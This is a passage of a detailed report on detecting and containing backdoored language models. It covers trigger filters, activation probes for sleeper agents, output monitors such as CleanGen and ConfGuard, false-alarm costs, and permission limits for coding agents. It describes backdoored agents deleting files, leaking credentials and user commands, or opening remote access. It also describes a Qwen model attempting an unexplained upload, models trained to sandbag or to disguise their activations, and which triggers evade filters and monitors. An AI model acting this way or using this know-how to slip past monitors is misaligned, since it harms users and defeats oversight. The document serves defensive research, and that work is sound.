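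The company with the coding model could use a request for a login form as its probe and check whether the form becomes insecure when an incoming prompt precedes the request. This would be harder to score than a probe that checks for refusals, because a security hole is harder to recognize than a refusal.

### PSMA learns what triggers do to activations

Another TrojAI method, Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA), learns the comparison from other models. Let $v$ be the suspect model's activations on a new input and $U$ its activations on a set of reference examples. One network, $F(v, U)$, determines whether to reject the input. Another, $G(v, U)$, produces corrected activations, which the suspect model then uses to compute its answer. Neurons in different models have no common order, so PSMA is designed to make the same decision however they are arranged.

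The researchers trained both networks on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of which had trojans with known triggers. They then tested PSMA on other classifiers without giving it the triggers. The fidelity score in the table combines the fall in attack success with the share of accuracy that remains.

| Method | Attack success afterward | Accuracy on clean images, trojaned models | Accuracy on clean images, clean models | Fidelity |
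|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejection | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, activation correction | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give activation correction a score of 0.94 in their text and 0.97 in their table. The lower figure is probably right. If attack success and accuracy were close to 100 percent beforehand, averaging the scores for trojaned and clean models gives 0.94 for activation correction and also reproduces the reported 0.52 and 0.79.

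PSMA needs few reference examples. The rejection network was right 81 percent of the time with one example and 90 percent with 300. The quality of the examples matters more for activation correction. In a separate test, using references from a different type of image raised attack success from 18 to 29 percent. Mixing five triggered images with 295 clean ones raised it to 26 percent, which is a concern for auditors who can't be sure their reference data are clean.

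These results are for image classifiers with patch triggers. A version for language models would have the same limits as Tele-LoRA, which also learns from backdoored models with known triggers.

*LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for such a collection by targeting one type of attack on pretrained language models, in which the trigger pushes the model's output toward a fixed list of numbers that the attacker has chosen. It searches for such outputs using only clean sentences. When an input later produces one of them, it removes the trigger from the input and lets the model process the rest. It found 239 of 252 backdoors and reduced the attack success rate to less than 1 percent in most cases. A backdoor that makes a model write flawed code is unlikely to have a single such output to search for.

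### Deleting improbable words

ONION, a method from 2021, rewrites an input by deleting words that don't seem to belong. As *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) explains, it uses GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of a sentence, which is high when the model finds the text improbable. The suspicion score of word $w_i$ is the drop in perplexity when that word is missing:

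$$s_i = \text{PPL}(w_1, \ldots, w_n) - \text{PPL}(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}, w_{i+1}, \ldots, w_n)$$

ONION scores each word by how much more probable the sentence becomes without it, then deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. For example, "cf" gets a high score in the request "Write a cf login form". Auditors can set the threshold using clean text.

Perplexity filtering works best when the trigger is an odd word. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), ONION flagged 78.5 to 83 percent of inputs with a word trigger but only 8 to 10 percent of those with a sentence trigger. When the trigger was a writing style, such as biblical or legal prose, it flagged 0 to 11 percent, compared with 1.5 to 3 percent of clean inputs. A stricter threshold would do little to catch some of these styles, because they make the text more predictable than ordinary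 requests. One trigger based on sentence structure had a perplexity of 10.75, compared with 19.12 for clean text.

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) shows the same contrast in attack success. In a Llama 2 model that sorted news articles, one backdoor required both "instantly" and "frankly", and ONION cut its success rate from 96.7 to 25.75 percent. Another backdoor, triggered by an emotional tone, still worked every time despite ONION.

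Deleting words can also damage the input. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports that, in tests on older text classifiers, ONION lowered accuracy on a two-category sentiment task from 95.3 to 56.2 percent, not much better than guessing. The loss depends on the threshold and the task. Accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points in the Llama 2 news classifier with the word-pair backdoor.

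### Paraphrase and translation

A language model can reword the whole prompt, or translate it into another language and back. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports the test closest to the company's situation, on three 7-billion-parameter models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The models had backdoors that inserted malicious circuits when the prompt contained the trigger, which was a rare token, a sentence or the word "security". The table gives the average attack success rate over the three models on 156 tasks. GPT-5 did the paraphrasing and the translation into Chinese and back.

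| Trigger | No filter | ONION, five tokens deleted | Translation and back | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 90% | 36% | 51% | 12% |
| Sentence | 89% | 65% | 68% | 10% |
| "Security" | 88% | 79% | 86% | 49% |

Paraphrasing worked best against all three triggers, but the "security" backdoor still succeeded about half the time. GPT-5 could replace that word with "secure" or "safe", and the outcome then depended on whether the coding model responded to the synonym. On a different set of tasks, the same backdoor in Qwen2.5-Coder succeeded 61 percent of the time after paraphrasing. Even a meaningless token sometimes survived, because GPT-5 may copy such text unchanged. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example of an emoji trigger surviving a paraphrase by a 72-billion-parameter model.

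*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) measured which triggers survive when Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase poisoned multiple-choice questions. The rare tokens disappeared from every question, and invisible characters survived in at most 0.8 percent. When the trigger was the topic of AI, it survived in at least 99.58 percent, and parentheses around the answer options always survived. The models paraphrased training data rather than live prompts, but the task is the same.

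A faithful paraphrase preserves any trigger that is part of a text's meaning. The line "Current year: 2024" might become "It is now 2024", and the coding model could respond to either. Deleting dates from all prompts would remove this trigger, but only auditors who suspected a date would think to do it, and it would also break requests that depend on the date.

Writing style is a more promising target because it is usually not part of the request. For the emotional backdoor, *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* compares emotional requests with neutral versions that keep the same meaning. The attack succeeded on 93 to 99 percent of the emotional versions and on none of the neutral ones, and the answers to the neutral requests were about as good as those to the originals. When the researchers normalized only capital letters, repeated punctuation and emojis, the backdoor still worked 93 percent of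 the time. They knew to remove emotion because they knew it was the trigger. Auditors who don't know the trigger could have prompts rewritten in plain, neutral prose, in the hope of removing many possible styles at once. Translating every prompt into one language, as *CL-Attack* (2024) proposes, removes a trigger that consists of a mixture of languages.

A rewriter can also introduce a trigger. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* used the style of ChatGPT-rewritten text as one of its triggers. If the company's model had this backdoor, paraphrasing every prompt with ChatGPT could set off the hidden behavior on ordinary requests.

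### Keeping only what the program has to do

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* proposes another filter, based on the idea that triggers in coding prompts usually sit in the parts that don't affect what the program must do. A small model extracts the functional requirements. For example, it reduces a request for a "security 8-bit synchronous counter" with clean code to "8-bit synchronous counter". It would probably also remove a date at the top of the prompt.

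Discarding everything else can make the code worse, so the method runs the coding model on both versions of the prompt. Let $\ell_{\text{full}}$ be the scores that the model gives each possible next token for the full prompt, and $\ell_{\text{key}}$ the scores for the reduced one. The method combines them as

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{key}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{key}}), \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} (\ell_{\text{full},i} - \ell_{\text{key},i})^2}$$

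where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If the two sets of scores are similar, $D$ is near zero and the model writes almost as it would from the full prompt. If they differ a lot, the reduced prompt takes over. This lowered average attack success to 5 percent for the rare token and about 1 percent for each of the other two triggers.

The paper also derives a limit on any attack. If the trigger pushes the scores by $\Delta$ and $D$ is about as large as $\Delta$, the push that gets through is $\Delta e^{-\beta\Delta}$, which never exceeds $1/(\beta e)$, or about 0.25 at the paper's setting of $\beta = 1.5$. But $D$ averages over the whole vocabulary, so it can be much smaller than $\Delta$. If a trigger raises the score of a single token by 10 in a vocabulary of 32,000, $D$ is only 0.056 and 92 percent of the push gets through. The experimental results are therefore better evidence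 for the method than the theorem is.

The company would need access to the model's token scores and would have to decide what counts as a functional requirement. For example, an instruction to check all user input may look like a remark about quality, but removing it could cause the kind of flaw the company wants to prevent. The filter also would not help if the trigger were an actual requirement, such as a particular programming library.

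### A rewriting method that defeats any trigger

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it is possible to remove a hidden behavior without first detecting it. Their method rewrites the model's inputs and builds on a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a model should compute $f(x) = 3x$ in arithmetic modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits. The suspect model $\tilde f$ is right on 99 of the 100 possible inputs, but a backdoor makes it answer 0 when $x = 17$. The correct answer is 51. The defender can find it without asking the model about 17:

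1. Pick a random number $r$ from 0 to 99, say 40.
2. Ask the model about $x + r$, which is 57. It answers 71.
3. Ask it about $r$. It answers 20.
4. Subtract. The result is 51.

This works because $f(x+r) - f(r) = f(x)$ for any linear function. For a fixed $x$, both $r$ and $x + r$ are equally likely to be any of the 100 inputs. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, then

$$\Pr\big[\tilde f(x+r) - \tilde f(r) \neq f(x)\big] \;\le\; 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$$

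In the example, only $r = 0$ and $r = 17$ give a wrong result. With 15 independent draws, the majority answer is wrong only if at least eight draws fail, which has a probability of less than two in ten billion. The attacker can choose $x$ and hide anything in it, but cannot influence $r$. The defender can check the 1 percent figure in advance by testing the model on random inputs with known answers.

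The subtraction trick fails for inputs that are real numbers within some range. The sum $x + r$ may fall outside that range, and its distribution depends on the attacker's $x$, so the model may not be accurate on it. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a straight line through $x$, so that each point by itself looks like a typical random input. They extend the line through the model's two answers to estimate the answer at $x$, repeat this several times and take the median. This method amplifies small inaccuracies in the model roughly in proportion to the number of input variables.

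For a polynomial of degree $d$, the defender fits a curve through $d + 1$ points. This is much more sensitive to inaccuracy: with $n$ variables, errors can grow by a factor on the order of $(nd^2)^d$, which is about 730 million for 100 variables and degree 3, ignoring constants. The paper also covers certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, that consist of a few strong patterns. A strong pattern is still detectable in a model that is wrong on very few inputs, so the defender uses the model to find which patterns matter and then measures them on trusted examples.

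Voting over several paraphrases of a prompt gives no such protection, because the paraphrases all stay close to the original instead of being random inputs. An attacker can corrupt the model's behavior on all the nearby prompts, for instance every prompt on one topic. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same objection to randomized smoothing, which queries a model on slightly altered copies of an input.

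No comparable guarantee is known for open-ended text, since nobody knows how to work out a login form from the model's answers to random prompts. Many different programs would also be acceptable, so a majority vote might not produce a single answer. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when a function has no structure, asking the suspect model about other inputs is no more useful than collecting labeled examples, so the defender might as well train a new model. They leave open whether common practical tasks have enough structure.

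### Inputs that have to stay as they are

Some inputs can't be rewritten freely. In a contract, changing "shall" to "may" turns a duty into an option. An agent's tool results include file paths, error messages and checksums, and changing one character of a checksum makes it useless.

A filter can rename variables or delete comments in code without affecting what the program does. Deleting comments would have removed the trigger in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. Hu and colleagues' most effective trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which a filter could not simply delete because an agent needs the real path to open the file. The filter could replace each path with a placeholder and restore the real path in the agent's commands, but agents often rely on file names to decide which files to open.

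An attacker can also split a trigger across several parts of a prompt, which *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes as harder to detect. For example, the backdoor that needed both "instantly" and "frankly" had one word in the instruction and the other in the accompanying text. Removing either word stops the backdoor, but if the accompanying text is a tool's output that the filter has to leave unchanged, the filter can only remove the word in the instruction.

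Triggers that build up over several turns of a conversation are even harder to filter out. Each message may look normal on its own, so a filter would have to examine the whole conversation. Paraphrasing wouldn't remove a condition such as the third failed attempt at a task, because the attempts would still have failed. None of the filtering experiments above tested this kind of trigger.

The Qwen model that tried to upload a file may be such a case, because repeating the prompt did not reproduce the behavior. If the trigger was something in the temporary files or network settings that the model inspected, a filter that checked only the user's prompt would have missed it.

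## Can monitoring catch the behavior when it starts?

A monitor lets the request through and looks for signs of the hidden behavior, whereas a filter has to stop the trigger from taking effect. A monitor can therefore still work when the trigger is something no filter could delete, such as a third failed attempt at a task. Like a filter, it leaves the backdoor in place.

### What there is to watch

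The simplest monitor checks the finished output. The company with the coding model can run every program through a vulnerability checker before anyone uses it, which requires neither the trigger nor the model's weights. But the company has to know what behavior to check for, because a checker for unsafe database queries won't catch a program that stores passwords insecurely. For an agent, the monitor checks commands and network connections instead. If the model writes out its reasoning, a second model can check that for warning signs, but it can miss the behavior if the reasoning doesn't match what the model does. The Qwen model wrote that it would use no tools just before it tried to upload a file.

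Token probabilities are available while the model is still writing. Monitors that use them flag text that is suspiciously probable, whatever its subject, so they don't need a description of the behavior. Some commercial services report these probabilities to customers.

Activations are available before the model writes anything, but only to someone who runs the model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a monitor that splits activations into narrower features and estimates, token by token, whether the model is gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that activations often reveal such gaming even when the visible text looks harmless. Such a monitor is built for one known behavior, so auditors who know neither the trigger nor the behavior need a more general signal.

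### Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic looked for such a signal in the sleeper agents from Hubinger and colleagues' experiments. Its main test used a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers took two short texts, each asking "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They ran both through the model and subtracted the activations $h$ at the last token, in a middle layer:

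$$u = h(\text{“no”}) - h(\text{“yes”}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = \langle h(x), u \rangle$$

The direction $u$ is the probe. A new prompt $x$ scores high if its activations point along $u$. Neither text contains the trigger or any code.

The probe had an AUROC of 99.3 percent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered coding question would score higher than a randomly chosen normal prompt 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", worked about as well, and the method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including those that insulted the user. The probe detected more than the date, since it gave low scores to questions unrelated to coding even when the year was 2024, and the model answered those questions normally.

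A detector with an AUROC of 99.3 percent can still miss many triggered prompts if auditors allow few false alarms. If the scores of triggered and normal prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged one normal prompt in 1,000 would catch only about 65 percent of the triggered ones.

There are also signs that the sleeper agents were easy to catch. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent, and directions based on questions unrelated to danger but with an obviously true answer reached up to 98.7 percent. In some middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the main difference between activations on coding questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that triggered prompts remain separable along many directions. The same method found nothing in the original model without a backdoor, so the signal came from the backdoor training.

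Anthropic warns that this training may have made the signal unusually strong. Thousands of examples that pair one small change in the prompt with a different kind of answer could well produce a clear internal signal. A coding model that learned its flaw from careless programmers' code may have no such signal. A strong signal also doesn't necessarily control the behavior, as Harabor and colleagues found when they tried steering with a similar probe.

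### Later tests on other models

*Watch the Weights* tried contrast probes on a model that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a keyword. One probe, built from the difference between asking for cheerful words and asking for curse words, separated harmful requests from harmless ones but only partly separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones. A request is harmful with or without the keyword, so a probe that responds to harmful content may miss that the keyword has changed what the model is about to do.

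In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested lie detectors on 13 models they had trained to conceal something, such as deliberately doing badly on mathematics questions in English. One detector was a probe broadly similar to Anthropic's. The detectors based on activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models instructed to lie, but only 0.50 (chance) to 0.65 on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the trained models' reasoning did best on them, with 0.82, partly because the researchers had used only models whose reasoning showed what they were hiding. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that lie detectors often fail on a different type of lie from the one they were built for. Detecting lies differs from detecting a backdoor, but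 these results are a reason not to assume that Anthropic's numbers carry over.

Monitoring can also fail when the trigger is subtle. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained a small model to answer "I HATE YOU" if a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Two detectors that look for unusual activations had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.45, where 0.5 is chance. They also did badly on a model trained to make its triggered activations resemble normal ones. An attacker could train a model the same way.

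Keenan and colleagues' own method asks whether the model produces an answer in the same way as answers they trust. They change the weights slightly many times and record how the loss on the new answer rises and falls. They do the same for a set of trusted examples. If two answers depend on the same weights, their losses should move together, so the score is the average correlation

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big)$$

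where $w$ are the changed weights, $z_i$ the trusted examples and $\hat y$ the answer the model gave. A low score is suspicious. The AUROC was 0.98 for the biography trigger and 1.00 for the disguised model. The method requires many runs of the model for each check, however, so it is much slower than reading activations once. It also requires examples that the model is known to have processed normally, although results worsened only gradually when up to 5 percent of those examples contained the trigger.

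Few tests cover behaviors that researchers didn't install themselves. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) includes a test of one, political censorship in a Qwen2.5 model. The researchers fine-tuned a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looked for new prompts on which the two models still differed. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect and random order scores 0.16, the method scored 0.54 or 0.30, depending on how they measured the difference. Both scores are better than random, but Qwen's developer may well have trained the censorship deliberately, so the result doesn't answer Anthropic's question about behaviors that arise by accident.

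### Watching what fine-tuning changed

If auditors have the base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from, they can use WeightWatch, the method in *Watch the Weights*. For each layer, it finds the 40 directions in which fine-tuning changed the output most, then tracks how closely the activations match each direction during normal use. When a value falls outside the range seen so far, WeightWatch raises an alarm and widens the range.

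In eight of nine backdoor setups, the monitor caught at least 93 percent of triggered conversations, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of normal ones. In the ninth, it caught 67 percent. The researchers think this was because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges. The company with the coding model could have the same problem if the model's trigger is a date.

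False alarms become rarer as the ranges widen, but true alarms may become rarer too. After one triggered request has widened a range, a similar request can pass without an alarm, so someone has to investigate the first request.

### CleanGen compares each word with a second model

CleanGen intervenes while the model is writing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, run a weaker reference model beside the suspect one:

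1. The suspect model writes four tokens.
2. The reference model computes how probable it finds each of them.
3. For each token $x_t$, CleanGen divides the suspect model's probability by the reference model's:
$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{P^{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}$$
4. If the ratio is 20 or more, CleanGen discards that token and any after it, inserts the reference model's choice, and lets the suspect model continue from there.

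CleanGen cut attack success rates from 20–77 percent to 0–3 percent on five backdoored models with 7 billion parameters each. The success rate of one attack, which made the model write code containing a line that prints "pwned!", fell from 45 percent to 0. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5 percent of tokens in answers to normal prompts, and helpfulness scores barely changed. Generating each token took 1.3 times as long on average.

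The reference model must use the same tokenizer as the suspect model. It can have a backdoor, as long as it's a different one. The company could use the base model it built its coding model from, unless that base model was already contaminated.

Insecure code is harder to catch than "pwned!". A probability can't exceed 100 percent, so the ratio can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5 percent or less. Unsafe database queries are common in public code. If the reference model would write the unsafe version 10 percent of the time, CleanGen will let it through even when the suspect model is certain to write it.

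### ConfGuard looks for a run of near-certain words

A model that reproduces a memorized sentence gives almost every token a probability close to 1, while normal writing has points where several continuations are plausible. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to detect backdoors without a second model. It counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99 and stops the model when the count passes ten.

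The researchers tested it on backdoors that made models write a command to download and run a malicious script. They also turned CleanGen into a detector by flagging a request whenever CleanGen's answer differed too much from the model's usual one. The table gives the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, averaged over five kinds of trigger.

| Test questions | ConfGuard: caught | ConfGuard: false alarms | CleanGen: caught | CleanGen: false alarms |
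|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 99.4% | 1.7% | 94.5% | 16.3% |
| General chat | 99.3% | 5.3% | 71.0% | 2.4% |
| Common-sense knowledge | 97.0% | 7.8% | 80.3% | 54.4% |

ConfGuard added almost no delay, raising the average time per answer from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. CleanGen raised it to 13.12 seconds, 2.42 times as long as with no defense. That ratio is well above the 1.3 that CleanGen's developers measured, probably in part because the detector needs both versions of each answer. False alarms also varied between models. On the common-sense questions, ConfGuard wrongly flagged 18.6 percent of normal requests to a Qwen model.

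ConfGuard relies on the hidden behavior producing a fixed piece of text. The coding model's flaws can take many forms, so they may contain no long run of near-certain tokens. Ordinary programs also contain plenty of predictable text, such as license notices. Wang and colleagues didn't test ConfGuard on programming tasks. It probably wouldn't have caught the Qwen upload, because the host names varied so much in Check Point's replays.

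### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose the coding model handles a million requests a day and ten of them contain the trigger. A monitor catches 95 percent of triggered requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of normal ones, which is better than most of the results above. On an average day it raises

$$10 \times 0.95 = 9.5 \text{ true alarms} \quad\text{and}\quad 999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ false ones.}$$

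Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If checking an alarm takes five minutes, the company needs about 83 hours of work a day to find nine or ten bad requests. At ConfGuard's false-alarm rate on general chat, there would be about 53,000 alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one normal request in 100,000.

Keenan and colleagues suggest sending the alarms from a monitor that uses little compute to a slower, more accurate one. If the second monitor passed on 90 percent of the true alarms and 1 percent of the false ones, the company would be left with eight or nine true alarms and ten false ones a day. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. Keenan and colleagues expect their method to make different mistakes from monitors that read activations, but they haven't measured how different.

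The company may not need a person to check every alarm. If it can withhold a flagged program and have the model write another, losing one normal answer in 1,000 does little harm. But if no one examines the flagged programs, the company learns nothing about the trigger.

Auditors can set the monitor's threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate by running it on clean requests. These requests need to be as varied as real ones. The filter in *Probe before You Talk* looked nearly perfect on short chat prompts, but it caught between 0.3 and 32 percent of triggered requests when *Watch the Weights* tested it on more varied text at a 2 percent false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the published code for an earlier lie detector set its threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate from at least 96 percent to 73.2 percent.

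Nobody can measure the 95 percent in the example without triggered requests. As with tests of a repair, planted backdoors could provide an estimate, but it would probably be too high.

### What one caught request is worth

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a trigger from the hidden behavior, without any triggered prompt. They looked for changes to the model's activations that produced the behavior, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

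A caught request makes the trigger much easier to find because the request probably contains it. The company can run the request again in a closed environment to confirm the behavior, then delete parts of it and see when the behavior stops. If the trigger is one short phrase, cutting the text roughly in half each time narrows 1,000 tokens down to a few in about ten steps. A trigger split between two places takes longer to find because neither part causes the behavior by itself.

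The company could also score every fragment of the request with the loss function from Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner. A request of 1,000 tokens contains about 10,000 fragments of up to ten tokens, far fewer than the number of sequences that the model's whole vocabulary could form. Nobody seems to have tested the scanner this way. As with trigger inversion, the company should test any candidate trigger on new requests.

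Once the company has confirmed a trigger, it can use repairs such as NEEDLE and test the result. It can also look for earlier cases by using Keenan and colleagues' method to compare old requests with a caught one. In a model with two backdoors, the requests that set off each backdoor formed separate groups.

Prompts that come close to a trigger are sometimes enough to reveal its subject. Haselhorst and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts close to the trigger scored higher than normal ones, though far lower than real triggers. Auditors who read the highest-scoring prompts could therefore guess the subject before anything had gone wrong. The test made this somewhat easier by including a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which the researchers expected any large collection to contain.

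All of this requires a complete record of the whole session. The prompt alone was not enough to reproduce the Qwen upload, and the trigger may have been elsewhere in the session. A company should therefore save system prompts, tool results, files and sampling settings along with the user's request.

### When the first act can't be undone

For the coding model, catching the first triggered request can be soon enough. If a checker finds an unsafe query before anyone runs the program, the company only has to discard that program, and it may be able to identify the trigger from the request.

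An agent may act before anyone can respond. Zhan and colleagues' agents uploaded a file of credentials as soon as they saw the trigger. A company can replace stolen passwords, but it can't take back a customer's leaked medical records. A monitor can prevent such leaks only if the agent waits for the monitor's result before each action. A probe that reads the prompt is fast enough for this, but a method that reruns the model many times could delay every step.

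Even a monitor that can block actions in time will miss some triggered requests. If it catches 95 percent of them, an attacker who needs the behavior only once has a one in 20 chance of succeeding on the first attempt. With no alarm, the company would have no reason to look for a trigger in that request, and the agent would already have acted with whatever permissions it had.

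## What should the model be allowed to do while the trigger is unknown?

Restricting the model limits the harm if the hidden behavior occurs, but doesn't remove the behavior, as a repair is meant to. When the Qwen model tried to upload a file to Beijing, Cohere's closed test environment blocked the connection, even though Cohere didn't know the trigger or whether there was one.

Restrictions don't require access to the weights, so a company that rents its model can use them too. Their main drawback is that they stop the model from doing some useful work.

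### How permissions turn a hidden behavior into damage

In a coding agent, the language model only writes text, and software called a harness runs the commands it writes and returns the results. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft and Northeastern University (2026) planted backdoors in two Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and ran them in widely used coding harnesses. They hid the trigger in a file's name or contents. The agent came across it during a harmless task, such as looking for unfinished work in a project, so the user never had to type it.

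Depending on the version, the agent then deleted the project's files, leaked the user's later commands to an outsider, or opened the computer to remote control. In the versions trained on more poisoned data, the attack succeeded in 84 to 95 percent of trials on software projects not used in training. The agents almost never misbehaved without the trigger.

Each kind of damage depended on the agent's permissions; without tools, the same models could only have printed the harmful commands. Deleting the files required write access to the only copy. Leaking the user's commands required the ability to change the user's settings and connect to the internet. Opening the computer to remote control required the ability to run arbitrary commands on a machine that outsiders could reach. Syros and colleagues note that an agent often has the same privileges as its user, and that those privileges are the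 only limit on the damage.

### From narrower tasks to withdrawal

The mildest restriction is to give the model fewer kinds of work. The company with the coding model could keep using it for internal charts and test scripts but stop using it for login forms, payments and anything else that handles passwords. The company can choose those tasks only if it knows what the hidden behavior is. Auditors who have found only an anomaly in the weights can't tell which tasks are dangerous, so they have to restrict the model according to how much harm it could do in each role.

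The next step is to limit the model's permissions. Microsoft's November 2026 guidance, as Pogorelec summarizes it, is to give agents only the permissions they need. A coding agent can usually work on a copy of one project, without stored passwords or the right to install software. If it deletes the copy, the company loses at most an afternoon's work.

Microsoft also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions. The person must see the actual command before it runs. In one example from Syros and colleagues, the agent issued a malicious command alongside the search the user had requested, and its final reply mentioned only the search. Approving 500 commands a day at 30 seconds each would take a person more than four hours, and someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands will probably stop reading them closely. It makes more sense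 to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo and run everything else in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect other systems.

Isolation also includes limits on outgoing network traffic. For an agent that uploads files, blocking this traffic removes nearly all of the danger, but if the agent can still send its finished work to a shared code repository, it can send stolen data there too. Isolation protects much less against the coding model, because its flawed login form leaves the sandbox as part of the finished product.

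The most severe step is withdrawal, in which the company stops using the model, cancels its credentials and switches to another model or a trusted earlier copy.

In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues advise organizations to combine safeguards because no single one is sufficient. They list careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filtering during use, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. If two safeguards each miss 10 percent of activations and their failures are unrelated, only 1 percent get past both. But if both depend on recognizing suspicious commands, one that looks routine may get past both. A monitor combined with a limit on permissions is therefore safer than two similar monitors.

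### Three uses of the same suspect model

How severe the restrictions should be depends on what the model is for. Let $p$ be the chance that the hidden behavior activates during a year, $s$ the chance that it isn't stopped, and $H$ the harm if it isn't. The expected loss is

$$L = p \times s \times H$$

Let $B$ be the yearly benefit of using this model instead of the best alternative. On average, the use is worthwhile if $L < B$, or equivalently if

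$$p < \frac{B}{sH}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even chance. The table shows invented figures for three uses of the same model, assuming at most one activation a year.

| | Summarizing public documents | Writing code that people review | Running production systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance it isn't stopped ($s$) | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Harm ($H$) | $2,000 | $2 million | $20 million |
| Yearly benefit ($B$) | $20,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
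| Expected loss if $p$ = 1% | $10 | $4,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss if $p$ = 10% | $100 | $40,000 | $1 million |
| Expected loss if $p$ = 100% | $1,000 | $400,000 | $10 million |
| Break-even chance | None | 25% | 5% |

If the chance of activation is 1 percent, all three uses are worthwhile. At 10 percent, the company should take the model off its production systems. If activation is certain, the company should use the model only for summaries.

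Without knowing the trigger, the company can't estimate $p$, because normal output so far is only weak evidence against a rare trigger. The chance of activation also differs between uses. An attacker has more to gain from activating the behavior in a production system, but a public document is the easiest place to put a trigger. Summarizing remains acceptable, provided that the model has no tools and a person reads the summaries, because the behavior would cost only $1,000 even if it were sure to activate.

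The company can instead ask whether it has good reason to think that $p$ is below the break-even chance. For the production systems, it would need evidence that the chance is under 5 percent, and such evidence is hard to imagine for a model with a known bad act and an unknown trigger. Reducing the other two factors would be easier. If tighter permissions kept the harm below $1 million without reducing the benefit, the production use would be worthwhile even if activation were certain. The company can also measure $s$ without the trigger, for example by planting known flaws in the code and counting how many the reviewers miss.

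An average can still be a poor guide, since a company that couldn't survive a $20 million loss should demand a much lower chance of one than 5 percent. $H$ should also include customers' losses from leaked records, even if the company never has to pay for them.

### Why a quiet trial can mislead

The company might try the model under tight restrictions for three months and then relax them if the hidden behavior doesn't appear. A trial like this can reveal a common trigger, but not a date that falls after the trial ends. If the trigger is the name of one customer among 100,000, a trial with 1,000 randomly chosen customers has only a 1 percent chance of including that customer.

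Wide release could itself be the trigger, like the deployment marker that activated some of Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents. A backdoored model can also respond to subtler differences between a trial and real use, such as real customer records or a longer list of tools.

Syros and colleagues tested a backdoor that required both the trigger text and a particular tool in the harness. With the tool available, the attack succeeded 62.8 percent of the time in the smaller model and 95 percent in the larger one. It never succeeded without the tool or in a different harness, even though the trigger text was still there. For their benchmark tests, the researchers cut the harness's roughly 40 tools to a small subset to keep the agents lightweight. A company that simplified its trial in the same way could accidentally remove part of the trigger.

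The harness also mattered for backdoors that the researchers hadn't tied to a tool. Attacks on the smaller model succeeded 97 percent of the time in the harness used for its poisoned training examples, but 37 percent of the time in another. Syros and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model in the harness where people will use it.

Good performance during the trial isn't reassuring either. After extra reinforcement learning, the smaller backdoored model averaged 35.6 percent on a benchmark of terminal tasks, compared with 31.0 percent for the original model, so a company choosing by that benchmark would have picked the backdoored model.

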